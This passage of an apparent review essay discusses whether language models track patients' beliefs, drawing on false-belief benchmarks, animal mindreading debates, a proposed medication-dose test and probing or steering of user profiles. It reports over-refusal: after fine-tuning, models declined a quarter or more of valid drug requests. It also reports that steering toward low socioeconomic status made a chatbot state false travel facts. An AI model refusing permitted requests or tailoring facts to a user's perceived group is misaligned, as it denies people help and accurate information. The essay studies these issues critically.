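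An earlier study by the same group had found that the models could match the names almost perfectly. Even so, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B with 47. Llama3-70B refused most often, but in only 21 cases. These models are now old, and the rates may be very different in current ones. But the experiment shows that a model can get a fact right when tested on it and still not use it when a question assumes the opposite.

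Telling the models that they were allowed to refuse raised refusals to 31 of 50 for GPT-4o and 32 for GPT-4. When the prompt also reminded them to recall how the drug names were related, both refused 47 times and explained that the drugs were the same. Given both hints, Llama3-8B began to refuse outright in 33 cases, but without giving the right reason. These refusals avoid spreading false information, but the patient would still think there were two drugs.

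The researchers then trained two of the models further (fine-tuning) on 300 false requests about drugs, each paired with a clear refusal. On cancer drugs that weren't in the training set, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100 out of 100, and it gave the correct reason in 79. The effect also carried over to other subjects, such as writers and their pseudonyms.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models learned to put their factual knowledge ahead of the user's request. The 79 correct explanations support this, but the models may also have learned to refuse any request that compared two names. A model that did so would have done well, because all the test sets involved two names for the same thing. When the researchers tried 20 valid requests, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama3-8B with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a reasonable balance because the models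 explained their refusals and their scores on general benchmarks barely changed. Twenty requests is a small sample, but refusing a quarter or more of them seems high.

### Acknowledging a belief

A nurse correcting the man with the inhalers might say, "I can see why you thought the steroid would help you breathe." To say this, she has to acknowledge his belief while rejecting it. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can acknowledge a false belief.

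Their benchmark, KaBLE, starts from 500 true sentences in ten subjects and a false version of each. In one pair, the true sentence is that children get rickets from a lack of vitamin D or calcium in their diet, and the false version has vitamin B instead. The researchers put all 1,000 sentences into 13 question templates, which gives 13,000 questions. In a first-person item, the user says "I believe that" followed by the sentence, then asks "Do I believe that" followed by the same sentence. Third-person items have the same form but use "James believes" or "Mary believes". The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable. The correct answer to both kinds of item is yes, whether the sentence is true or false.

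The test covered fifteen models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama. When a user stated a belief and asked whether he held it, the models confirmed that he did 92.1 percent of the time on average if the belief was true, but only 54.4 percent of the time if it was false. Their accuracy on beliefs attributed to other people was 80.7 percent. In one example, a user says he believes that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis and asks whether he believes it. GPT-4o replies that this can't be determined.

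Suzgun and colleagues see these results as a sign that models don't properly distinguish belief from fact. However, a model that answers "no" may be trying to help. People hardly ever ask whether they hold a belief they have just stated, so a cooperative listener might assume that the user wants to know whether the belief is correct, and answer "no" because it is false.

This reading explains much of the pattern. If the belief is true, "yes" is the correct answer to both questions, so a model that always judged the fact would still do well. The reading also explains why the models did better with James, because "Does James believe it?" is harder to mistake for a request to check a fact. A model that couldn't distinguish a false belief from the truth should have had as much trouble with James as with the user.

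The gap between first and third person probably has more to do with how models interpret the question than with an inability to represent false beliefs, but this doesn't explain all the errors, and the rest look like real mistakes. Answering "Undeterminable" neither acknowledges the user's belief nor corrects it, so it doesn't seem to help anyone. The models also got nearly a fifth of the third-person items wrong, and denying that James believes something isn't a useful correction for anyone.

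The fixed answers make this hard to settle, because a model could not reply, "Yes, you do, but it isn't true." A free reply would show whether it could both acknowledge the belief and correct it. Even then, acknowledging a belief would be weak evidence of tracking it, since the model only has to repeat the previous sentence. Asking which vitamin a parent with the rickets misconception will buy would be more informative. A model that corrects the parent and then predicts that they will buy vitamin D has lost track of the parent's belief.

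All fifteen models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may do much better, since in Yeltekin's programming test Claude Opus 5 could nearly always answer as a student with a given misconception would. But in that test the model was told to reason from the misconception. When a patient asks a question based on a false belief, the model has to decide whether to correct the belief, acknowledge it or do both.

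### Corrections that change beliefs

A refutation text states a misconception and explains why it is wrong. Educational psychologists have found that readers usually give up more misconceptions after reading one than after reading an ordinary explanation. Much of this research is about students learning science, so it may not apply fully to a patient who has used an inhaler the same way for years. Still, it is a reason to prefer a reply that states the man's belief to one that only repeats "every morning and evening".

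Models don't reliably choose that kind of reply. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o respond to mistakes from real mathematics tutoring sessions. One pupil had answered 99 when asked for 6 times 9 plus 2. Without guidance on how to respond, GPT-4o said it could see where the confusion might have come from and worked through the sum to reach 56, but it never said what the confusion was. The pupil may have added 9 and 2, then multiplied by 9 instead of 6, or may have guessed. In another reply, written with guidance, GPT-4o asked the pupil to work out 6 times 9 and then add 2. That gives the pupil a chance to find the error, though it doesn't ask how they got 99 either.

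Cho and colleagues compared several kinds of guidance for GPT-4o. Its replies scored higher for how useful, caring and human they sounded when it used steps it had extracted from tutoring conversations than when it used steps that expert tutors had described. GPT-4o gave the scores itself, and experienced tutors checked a sample. The study didn't measure whether pupils stopped making the mistake.

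A clear refutation may not be enough to correct some beliefs. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* discusses a patient who asks whether he could have caught HIV from a door handle. A skilled clinician would try to arrange experiences that contradict what the patient fears will happen. A model that goes along with the fear may list unlikely ways it could come true and add reassurance, which strengthens the prediction that treatment is meant to weaken. This is a clinical argument, not a measurement of patient outcomes, but it shows why a correction has to suit the reason someone holds a belief. This patient may have already heard the explanation many times, whereas an explanation may be all the man with the inhalers needs.

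The benchmarks grade a single reply, so a model that corrects the man and then asks which inhaler he would use in an attack scores no better than one that only corrects him.

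## Testing whether a model follows cues or tracks what the patient knows

A model learns what a patient believes only from text, so any phrase that reveals a false belief could also trigger the right reply without the model tracking the belief. Comparative psychologists, who study how minds differ across species, have argued for decades about the same problem in chimpanzee research. Much of what they worked out also applies to medical chatbots.

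### The behavior-reading problem

In experiments by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one waited on opposite sides of a room while an experimenter hid food in one of two cups between them. Low-ranking chimpanzees usually leave food that a dominant one is about to take. They went for the food more often when the dominant one had not seen the experimenter hide it, which suggests they understood what the dominant one had seen and therefore knew.

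Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, rejected this conclusion. They accept that chimpanzees form general categories of behavior, such as "threat display", and learn what tends to follow them. But a chimpanzee with no idea of seeing or knowing would do just as well with the rule "leave food alone if the dominant was facing the food when it went into the cup". Swapping in a dominant that had not watched doesn't rule out this explanation, because the chimpanzee can apply the rule to each animal separately. Povinelli and Vonk expected each new control to lead to another, "with no end in sight".

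A chimpanzee can only work out what a rival has seen by noticing where the rival was and which way it was facing. Anyone who credits chimpanzees with mindreading must therefore also credit them with behavior-reading, and the mental state becomes an extra step that needs its own evidence. So mindreading is not clearly the simpler explanation, even though a single idea covers many different tricks. Derek Penn and Povinelli later turned this need for separate evidence into a condition on experiments. As Halina (2015) explains in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, they want researchers first to rule out that the animal used observable regularities alone.

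The argument applies equally to a chatbot. Suppose a clinic has cut a patient's dose of a blood pressure drug from 10 mg to 5 mg, and she has not opened the message about it. The chatbot predicts that she will take 10 mg tonight. It may have represented that she doesn't know about the change, or it may have learned from its training text that people with unopened messages carry on as before. In either case, it uses the unopened message to make the same prediction.

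### Thirty links or eleven

*When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* (Whiten, 2011) proposed an answer before Povinelli and Vonk wrote, since the chapter dates from 1996 and its publisher put it online in 2011. Whiten proposes that an animal represents a mental state if it groups many different situations under one internal state, which then guides many different actions. This internal state is called an intervening variable because it comes between what the animal perceives and what it does.

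The patient with the new dose shows why this might be efficient. At least six cues could suggest that she has missed the message: the portal lists it as unopened, the clinic used an old email address, her phone has been in for repair since last week, she complains that she can't log in, she asks when the clinic will get back to her, or she mentions her "usual two tablets". The chatbot should then do five things differently: predict that she will take the old dose, tell her about the new one, ask whether she has seen the message, expect her tablets to run out sooner, and suspect the old dose as the cause if she still has side effects next week.

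links without an estimate = cues × responses = 6 × 5 = 30

links through one estimate = cues + responses = 6 + 5 = 11

A seventh cue would need five more links in the first case, but only one more in the second. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading*, makes the general point that explanations without mental states are more economical for simple feats, but less so as the feats become more complex. He also doubts that this settles whether an animal has a concept of minds.

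He is right to doubt it, since the count shows only that a single estimate needs fewer links. Thirty links are few for a model with billions of parameters, and its training text may well include examples of most of them. The pressure to compress what a model learns is some reason to expect it to use one estimate, but it doesn't show that any particular model does.

The estimate might also be about something other than what the patient knows. *Snipping or Editing?* (Andrews, 2016) suggests that a chimpanzee could group seeing and hearing together under "detection", as litmus paper detects acid, without any concept of a mind. Similarly, all eleven of the chatbot's links could pass through an estimate that the message is unopened, which is a fact about the portal. They could also pass through a reader profile such as "disorganized patient", which would lead the chatbot to expect both missed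 appointments and missed dose changes. So evidence for an intervening variable counts against pure cue-following, but it doesn't distinguish a profile from a knowledge-state model. Distinguishing them requires showing that the estimate is specific to this person and this fact.

### Cues that nobody has seen before

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested testing for such an estimate with a cue that the animal has never seen anyone use. In Povinelli and Vonk's version, a chimpanzee tries on two buckets and finds that she can see through the blue one but not the red one. She then meets two people, one wearing each bucket, having never seen anyone wear them before. If she begs for food from the person in the blue bucket, she can't be relying on how bucket-wearers have behaved in the past, and Povinelli and Vonk would accept this as good evidence that she represents the person as seeing her.

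*Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) describes a test of this kind. When another raven can see them, ravens hide food more quickly and return less often to improve the hiding place. The researchers taught ravens to look through a peephole into the next room, then gave them food to hide while a loudspeaker in that room played raven sounds. With the peephole open, nine ravens behaved much as if another bird were watching. But they did not reliably avoid the part of the room visible through the hole. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that dogs failed a comparable test.

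Andrews doesn't think such tests settle the question. A chimpanzee that has worn the dark bucket may have learned only that wearers can't do much, which is again a fact about behavior. Halina agrees that no single experiment can rule out behavior-reading, because anyone who can infer a mental state from a cue, and an action from that state, could also infer the action directly from the cue. She therefore looks for evidence across many experiments. If chimpanzees respond the same way to closed eyes, a turned head and an opaque barrier, which look nothing alike, the best explanation is that they are responding to what those situations have in common, namely that the other animal can't see. She also objects that the behavior-reading account makes no predictions of its own, since its defenders add a new rule after each result.

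Halina's argument seems right for apes but weaker for language models. Unlike an ape, a model has been trained on many stories in which people miss information because they didn't read a letter, lost a phone or left the room, and those stories describe what the people did next. Success across a variety of familiar cues is therefore less convincing evidence that the model tracks what a patient knows. A suitable test needs a cue that is new to the model as well as to the patient.

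Researchers could invent a cue by showing the model some past records in which a gray square sits beside each message that later surprised the patient and a green dot beside each message the patient had acted on, without explaining either symbol. The model would then see a gray square beside the message about the new dose. If it has a single estimate of what the patient knows, the square should affect all five responses, including ones that never appeared in the examples. If it has learned only that the square goes with surprise, it may mention surprise and still get tonight's dose wrong.

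The philosopher Elliott Sober proposed another test, which Andrews describes and criticizes. Chimpanzees prefer to steal food through an opaque tunnel and through a silent trapdoor. If both preferences depend on a single estimate of what the owner notices, a chimpanzee that makes one choice should be more likely to make the other, even when the cues stay the same. Researchers could adapt this test for a model by writing 100 versions of the patient's story that differ only in details such as her name and the weekday. Suppose the model predicts the old dose in 80 versions and tells the patient about the change in 70. Both responses should occur together in about 56 versions if they are independent, but could do so in as many as 70 if they depend on the same estimate. However, awkward wording in a version could also make both responses fail, and Andrews's objection still applies because a shared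 estimate need not be an estimate of anything mental.

For medicine, the last objection may not matter much. If a system correctly estimates that a patient is unaware of a new dose, updates that estimate for the right reasons and uses it in everything it does, then it models what the patient knows in every sense that matters in a clinic. Andrews herself suggests that in some cases, knowledge of behavioral regularities is knowledge of mental states.

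### False-belief tests of language models

Researchers have given language models the human version of these tests since at least 2022, using stories like the one about Maxi and the chocolate. As Steele, Wen and Han (2026) recount in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT models solved standard false-belief tasks about as often as young children do, and argued that the ability had emerged from learning to model language. Tomer Ullman then found that small changes to the stories made performance collapse. Shapira and colleagues found similar fragility in stress tests, and they and Ullman took this as a sign that the models were using shortcuts.

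A small change to Maxi's story illustrates one possible shortcut. If the cupboards have glass doors, Maxi will see the chocolate as soon as he returns and go straight to it. A model that has learned to answer these stories with the old location will wrongly predict that he looks there.

A model can also infer what someone believes without applying that inference. Gu and colleagues created the SimpleToM benchmark in 2024 to test for this gap. Using programming questions, Yeltekin found a similar gap in Qwen3-coder:30b but not in Claude Opus 5, though the test specified which misconception the models should reason from.

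According to Steele and colleagues, Riemer and colleagues (2025) object that the benchmarks rely on a self-consistency that the models lack. When a child says that Maxi will look in the first cupboard, we assume that the same understanding will guide what the child does next, such as calling out to warn him. A model might answer a question correctly and then act as though it had given the wrong answer, so its score would be weak evidence of how it treats a patient.

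*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), which tested GPT-3, had already offered two interpretations of success on the false-belief task. Models may implicitly represent other people's beliefs, or the task may not be a valid measure of that ability.

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) repeated that experiment with 41 open-weight models from five families. They used 12 stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it while the first is either present or away. Each story has 16 versions, making 192 passages. Each passage ends with a phrase such as "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two places. Every version mentions each place twice, and the researchers varied which place came first and which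 came last.

In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities depended reliably on whether the character had been there for the move. The models chose the right place 56.4 percent of the time on average, and the best models did so 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.7 percent for 613 human participants and 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters.

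These figures describe small and medium-sized models. The largest in the main sample had around 32 billion parameters. Trott and colleagues left out closed frontier models because developers reveal too little about how they train them. The count of 14 is probably an underestimate, since 12 stories and a strict correction for multiple tests make it hard to detect a weak effect. The comparison with people is more robust. For every model, whether the character had seen the move helped to predict people's answers even after accounting for the model's probabilities. So people were using something these models had not fully picked up from text.

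Trott and colleagues also found that models were more likely to choose the book's old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", whether or not John had seen the move. People showed the same bias about as strongly as a typical model did. One plausible explanation is that writers tend to use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or false. This matters for test writers because a model could get a false-belief question right partly by following the cue "thinks".

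Steele and colleagues designed their stories so that models couldn't rely on shortcuts. In one, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The correct answer is that Carol thinks the cup is blue. The order of the painting varies, so a model that repeats the last color will do well on some versions and badly on others. Qwen2.5-3B got 87 percent right overall, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the two orders. Three models with 7 billion parameters solved the task in either order, and GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 made no errors in 60 questions each.

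Those results look better than Trott and colleagues', probably because the task is easier. Steele and colleagues state whom Carol saw, while in the other stories the reader has to infer what John knows from his absence. A model could solve the Carol question with the rule "give the color that goes with the person after 'sees'". The questions also ask only what Carol thinks, not what she will do.

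GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 are well behind the current frontier, so newer models very likely pass simple items like these too. Another set of similar items would therefore be fairly uninformative. A more useful test would vary the cues and measure how the model uses its answer.

### The dose-change test

The patient with the halved dose can be the basis for such a test. She takes amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, as two 5 mg tablets every evening. On Monday morning, the clinic messages her through its online portal to take only one tablet from now on, because her ankles have swollen. At noon she asks the clinic's chatbot whether she can get a flu shot when she comes in on Thursday. The chatbot can see her record, which contains the old dose, the new dose and the portal's log.

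In half the conversations, the log shows that she opened the message at 9:40, and in the other half it shows that she has not opened it. Within each half, the researchers also vary whether her question is fluent or full of errors ("can i have my flue jab thurs wen i come in"). The clinical facts and what she asks stay the same in all four versions.

The researchers then take three measurements. The first two are the reading level of the chatbot's reply and whether the reply mentions the new dose, even though the patient asked only about a vaccination. The third is the chatbot's answer when asked how many tablets she will take tonight. The researchers ask this in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question can't prompt the chatbot to mention the dose in its reply.

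| Account | Reading level | Predicted dose tonight | Mentions the new dose unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-following | Simpler for error-filled writing | The dose that the wording favors, such as the last one mentioned | Depends on individual cues, with no steady relation to the prediction |
| Reader profile | Simpler for error-filled writing | Much the same whether or not she opened the message; perhaps 10 mg more often for error-filled writing | More often for error-filled writing, whether or not she opened the message |
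| Knowledge-state model | May or may not change | 10 mg if she has not opened the message, 5 mg if she has | More often if she has not opened the message, in either style |

Reading level is the least informative column, because under all three accounts the chatbot could write more simply for someone who makes mistakes. Mentions of the new dose also need careful interpretation. A cautious chatbot might tell every patient about it, which would be good practice but wouldn't show what the chatbot represents. Conversely, a chatbot might correctly predict 10 mg but fail to use that estimate, answering only the question about the vaccination. This would be the same gap that SimpleToM describes, and here it could harm the patient.

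The predictions can be scored by comparing averages. Let P be the percentage of runs in which the model predicts the old dose:

effect of reading = average of (P unopened − P opened) over the two writing styles

effect of writing = average of (P error-filled − P fluent) over opened and unopened messages

In an invented example, a model predicts the old dose in 90 percent of runs for a fluent patient who has not opened the message, and in 95 percent for one who makes writing errors. When the patients have opened it, the figures are 5 and 35 percent. The average effect of opening the message is (85 + 60) ÷ 2 = 72.5 percentage points, and the average effect of writing errors is (5 + 30) ÷ 2 = 17.5. This model responds mainly to what the patient has had a chance to learn, but it also predicts more often that patients who make writing errors will miss the point of a message they have opened.

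That expectation could be reasonable, because opening a message is different from understanding it, and some patients read an instruction and carry on as before. But the study of Kaiser patients found that writing is a poor guide to self-reported health literacy, so 30 points seems far too much. Nurses could predict the dose in the same cases to provide a benchmark for how much the patient's writing should count.

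### Controls

A model could produce the bottom row of the table without representing what the patient knows, just by linking "unopened" to the old dose. The basic design rules out the simplest forms of the other two accounts, but further controls are needed to make this kind of shortcut less plausible.

Recency is the easiest to deal with. Half the records should mention the old dose last, and half the new one. Researchers should report accuracy separately for each order, as Steele and colleagues do, since a large difference would suggest that the model is repeating whichever dose came last. In half the cases, the dose should go up from 5 mg to 10 mg. If it always fell, a model that always predicts the higher dose would look right about every patient who has not opened the message.

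To prevent copying, every version should contain both doses equally often. Steele and colleagues found that on questions about what one character thinks another believes, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 94 percent when the story mentioned only one color, but 28 percent when it mentioned two. A stricter control is to ask for a number that appears nowhere in the text. For example, a patient with 20 tablets on Monday morning will have 12 left on Friday morning if she keeps taking two every evening, and 16 if she takes one. A wrong number could be an arithmetic mistake, so the model should also solve the same sum without the story.

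Explicit statements of ignorance are the hardest cues to control. Phrases such as "has not opened the message" or "doesn't know about the change" may be enough on their own to make a model answer with the old dose. A test could use the same words where they should make no difference. For example, the record could show that the patient has opened the message about her dose but has not opened one about parking, or that her son has not opened his copy. A test could also leave the words out and say instead that her phone is being repaired or that the clinic used an old address, so that the model has to infer that she missed the message. The question about tonight's dose should also avoid "thinks", because of the bias that Trott and colleagues found.

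In the most revealing versions, the log no longer indicates what the patient knows. In one, she hasn't opened the message, but a pharmacist phoned her an hour ago and explained the new dose. A model that tracks the portal will predict two tablets, whereas one that tracks the patient will predict one. In another, someone opened the message at 9:40 on a tablet computer she shares with her husband, while she was in the dentist's chair. The log shows the message as opened, but she still doesn't know the new dose. In both versions a small detail reverses the answer, as glass doors on Maxi's cupboards would.

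A separate control is needed to test whether a model tracks which facts the patient knows or only how well informed she seems overall. In this control, the clinic sends her two messages, one giving her dose as one tablet and the other moving Thursday's appointment from 10:00 to 2:00, and she opens only the first. A model that tracks particular facts should predict that she will take one tablet tonight and arrive four hours early on Thursday. A model that only judges her well or badly informed would tend to predict that she gets both right or both wrong. If she opens only the second message, a model that tracks particular facts should predict that she will get the dose wrong and arrive on time.

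Each story has 16 versions, one for each combination of reading, writing style, order of mention and direction of the change. Trott and colleagues used the same number. With 12 stories, this would again come to 192 conversations, before adding the pharmacist, the shared tablet and the second message. More stories, with different drugs and different ways to miss a message, would be better because a result from 12 stories may reflect the stories as much as the model.

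### How far clinical studies meet these controls

Existing clinical studies include parts of this design, but neither *The MedPerturb Dataset* nor the study of targeted underperformance varies what the patient knows. *The MedPerturb Dataset* comes closest on writing style and compares models with clinicians, but it measures treatment recommendations.

Cancer-Myth and MedRedFlag involve patients' false beliefs, and Cancer-Myth also includes control questions without false beliefs. But neither has the model predict what the patient will do next or compares patients who differ only in what they have had a chance to learn.

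KaBLE, the benchmark by Suzgun and colleagues, is closer in logic to the dose-change test because it varies both whether a belief is true and who holds it, but it fails the copying control. DischargeBench measures what the simulated patient can recall, but not what the educator model thinks the patient has understood.

That last omission would take little work to fix. After each DischargeBench session, researchers could ask the educator to predict the patient's answers to the six comprehension questions, then compare its predictions with the patient's actual answers. An educator could predict many of the answers correctly just by treating everything it had mentioned as learned, so researchers would need to look at the questions the patient got wrong.

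## How models represent the kind of person they are talking to

The dose-change test compares a chatbot's answers, but researchers who have a model's weights can also examine its internal computations. If the model has a reader profile, some of the numbers it computes while reading a patient's message should reflect how educated or expert the writer seems, and changing those numbers should change how it explains things. Researchers use linear probes to look for these numbers and steering to change them. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so most of the results below come from small models with public weights, and the larger systems patients use may differ.

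### How probes and steering work

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In Llama-2-Chat 13B, the list has 5,120 numbers. The activations at the last token can reflect everything the model has read so far, so researchers usually measure there.

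To train a probe for education, researchers collect conversations with users whose education they know, run them through the model and save the activations from one layer. The probe has one weight for each activation. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−sum))

Training adjusts the probe's weights until its probabilities match the known labels as closely as possible. The researchers then test the probe on conversations they left out of training.

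Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values 2, −1 and 3, and a probe for "went to college" had weights 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The weighted sum is 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. The probe has found a pattern that correlates with having gone to college, but the model may never use that pattern when it writes its reply.

Steering tests whether it matters. The researchers add a multiple of some direction, such as the probe's weights, to the activations while the model is answering:

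new activations = old activations + strength × direction

A strength of −2 changes the three activations to 1, −3 and 2. The sum falls to −1.5 and the probability to 0.18. The probe's reading had to change because the researchers moved the activations along the probe's own weights. They want to know whether the model now writes as it would for someone who didn't go to college.

### TalkTuner

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype chatbot dashboard that applied both methods to Llama-2-Chat 13B, now a very old model. The dashboard showed users how the chatbot seemed to have classified them by age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let them change the classification. Chen, Wu and colleagues could not find real conversations labeled with these traits, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat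 to generate 13,900. Each prompt gave the imaginary user a trait and asked for a conversation that reflected it.

Before taking the activations, the researchers added the start of a chatbot message, "I think the [attribute] of this user is", with the trait filled in. The education probe distinguished between some schooling, high school, and college or beyond with 96 percent accuracy on held-out conversations.

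To test steering, the researchers wrote 30 questions for each trait and had the model answer each one twice, steered towards opposite ends of the trait. They then asked GPT-4 to match the two answers to the two kinds of user. When the education probe's weights were used as the steering direction, GPT-4 matched the answers correctly for 87 percent of the questions, compared with about half by guessing. The researchers also trained probes on the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence. These probes identified education slightly less accurately (93 percent), but steering with them worked for all 30 questions.

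The added sentence may explain the difference because it prompts the model to estimate the user's education. A probe trained there could be detecting an estimate that the model makes only when prompted. The model uses the activations at the end of the user's message to start its reply. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that the second set of probes learned from the varied tasks users had requested.

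Steering sometimes changed the facts the chatbot gave as well as its tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered its representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

### What the education probe may have learned

Chen and colleagues also used GPT-4 to check that the invented users fitted their labels. It agreed with the labels in 88 percent of conversations for age, 93 percent for gender and 95 percent for socioeconomic status. They give no figure for education, because GPT-4 could not conclusively determine a user's education unless the chat stated it.

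This makes the probe's 96 percent harder to interpret. GPT-4 may have been cautious, and might often have been right if forced to guess. Many of the chats may have stated the user's education, which would have made the probe's task easy. Or the probe may have learned cues, perhaps the choice of topics, that mark how GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write when they imitate someone with little schooling. The held-back conversations came from the same two models, so those cues would have worked on them too, even if real people with little schooling write very differently. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, object that TalkTuner's conversations convey the user's traits mostly through stereotypes.

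TalkTuner's user study doesn't settle this. After six turns, the dashboard was right 78 percent of the time on average for age, gender and education. But all 19 participants had at least a college degree, so a probe that always output "college" would have got everyone's education right.

Two later studies suggest that probes do much worse on real conversations. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on messages that opened with an explicit cue about the user. They scored the probes with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on them. The study treated the model's own answers to questions about the user as correct, so even these probes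 show only that the activations contain the model's guess, which could be wrong.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) compared models' guesses about people with what those people had reported about themselves. In one collection of real conversations, a probe on Gemma 3 12B predicted education no better than simple baselines. When asked to guess, Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, got education right about 33 percent of the time, the same as chance. Always choosing the most common level would have scored about 60 percent. Both methods did best on English proficiency. The participants mostly discussed values and controversial subjects, so a conversation about medicines might reveal more. But the results agree with the Kaiser study, where patients' messages were a poor guide to the health literacy they reported.

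A chatbot's profile of a user can be wrong and still affect its answers. One man in the TalkTuner study kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard classified him as female. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which the probe behind the dashboard was wrong about the participant but matched the chatbot's behavior. A chatbot that misjudges a patient's education could likewise give an explanation that is too simple or too technical for that patient.

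### A direction for expertise

A patient's knowledge of the subject matters more to an explanation than their level of schooling. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a representation of such knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

They wrote two sets of sentences that didn't mention any profession. The expert set included "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and the novice set included "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." They averaged the model's activations over each sentence, then over each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

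expertise direction = average for expert sentences − average for novice sentences

They could then give any message an expertise score, which measures how far its activations at the last token extend along this direction. They calculated the score by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction, adding up the products and dividing the sum by the direction's length.

The messages were questions that people might ask at work. GPT-5 wrote 100 for each of 20 common occupations, and they ranged from questions an apprentice might ask to those of someone with 20 years' experience. The researchers steered the models along the expertise direction at a middle layer and measured the reading level of the answers, averaging the Flesch-Kincaid grade with the score from a formula that counts words outside a list familiar to fourth-graders. Steering towards "expert" raised the reading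 level and steering towards "novice" lowered it, by amounts that varied with the occupation.

The score also varied with what users said about themselves. In nearly every occupation, it was higher when users asked about their own field, such as a developer asking about code. Adults scored higher than children in all three models, and in two of them college graduates scored higher than people who had never attended college.

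Fuentes and Mueller provide the closest evidence so far from inside a model about how tailoring works. They connected the model's estimate of how much the reader knows to the difficulty of its explanation, which clinicians try to adjust for each patient. TalkTuner's steering, by contrast, changed answers to fit a broad social category.

A higher reading level doesn't necessarily make an answer more suitable for an expert, though. In one published example, a developer asks Gemma-2-2B how to learn to read other people's code. When the model is steered towards "expert", its answer includes "ensure you have a solid grasp of fundamental programming concepts", which is advice for a beginner, though the words may be harder. The researchers chose the steering strengths partly by how much they changed the reading level on a sample of the questions, so the size of the effect is less informative than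 its direction.

Fuentes and Mueller then added a sentence such as "For reference, I'm a woman" to each question. They report that race and gender affected the expertise score but hardly changed the reading level of the answers. Gemma-2-2B, for instance, gave higher scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users. They conclude that testing only the answers can miss a bias inside the model.

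This part of the evidence is weaker. The chart's caption reports no significant differences in these scores by race or gender, which conflicts with the text, although the paper reports significant differences within particular occupations. Socioeconomic status had a clearer effect, and in most occupations high-income users got answers with harder text than low-income users did. However, Gemma-2-9B's expertise scores were high for low-income users, so if its answers to them were still simpler, something other than the expertise direction must have caused that.

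Stating an occupation reduced the differences between demographic groups in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, as it should if the models keep a profile of the reader. In Gemma-2-9B, it often increased them. Compared with versions of the models that had not been trained to follow instructions, the instruction-trained versions had wider gaps in reading level by age and education, so the models seem to have learned some of their tailoring during that training. The gap between high- and low-income users appeared only after instruction training.

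The study did not involve patients. The models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, the questions were about people's jobs, and the users described themselves in a fixed sentence. The study can't show whether a man who writes "presure pills" would get a lower expertise score, or whether the score would affect how a model explains blood pressure to him.

### Cues that users don't state

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether models infer a user's group when the user doesn't state it. They used templates to build conversations in which a simulated user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some of them stereotypical of a particular group. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian content, a probe on Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8 percent of conversations, compared with 7.4 percent after neutral content. For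 Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6 percent and 0 percent.

When the user asked, "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group, so a test that relied on direct questions would have missed whatever the probes detected. Less direct requests sometimes revealed it. For example, when asked for a story about the user's own cultural festival, Llama wrote one filled with Korean food and K-pop.

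Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. When white users' conversations contained stereotypes of another group, the probe on Gemma predicted that group more often than the one the users had stated. In a medical setting, a retired nurse might mention her profession and then ask several naive questions about her phone. If the model's profile of her shifted towards "novice", its explanation of her blood pressure tablets could become too simple.

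These readings may partly reflect a weakness in the probes. The researchers trained them on introductions in which users named their group or gave no information. Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on explicit cues transfer badly to natural conversation. A probe trained on the word "Asian" might respond to any mention of miso soup, whoever the speaker is, because the two are related in meaning. In neutral conversations, the age probes on Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" for no obvious reason.

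*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compares matched conversations instead of using a probe. GPT-4o wrote 50 scenarios, with several versions of each. One version hinted at a group without naming it, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration, and another had neutral details in the same places. Every version ended with the same request for five film recommendations.

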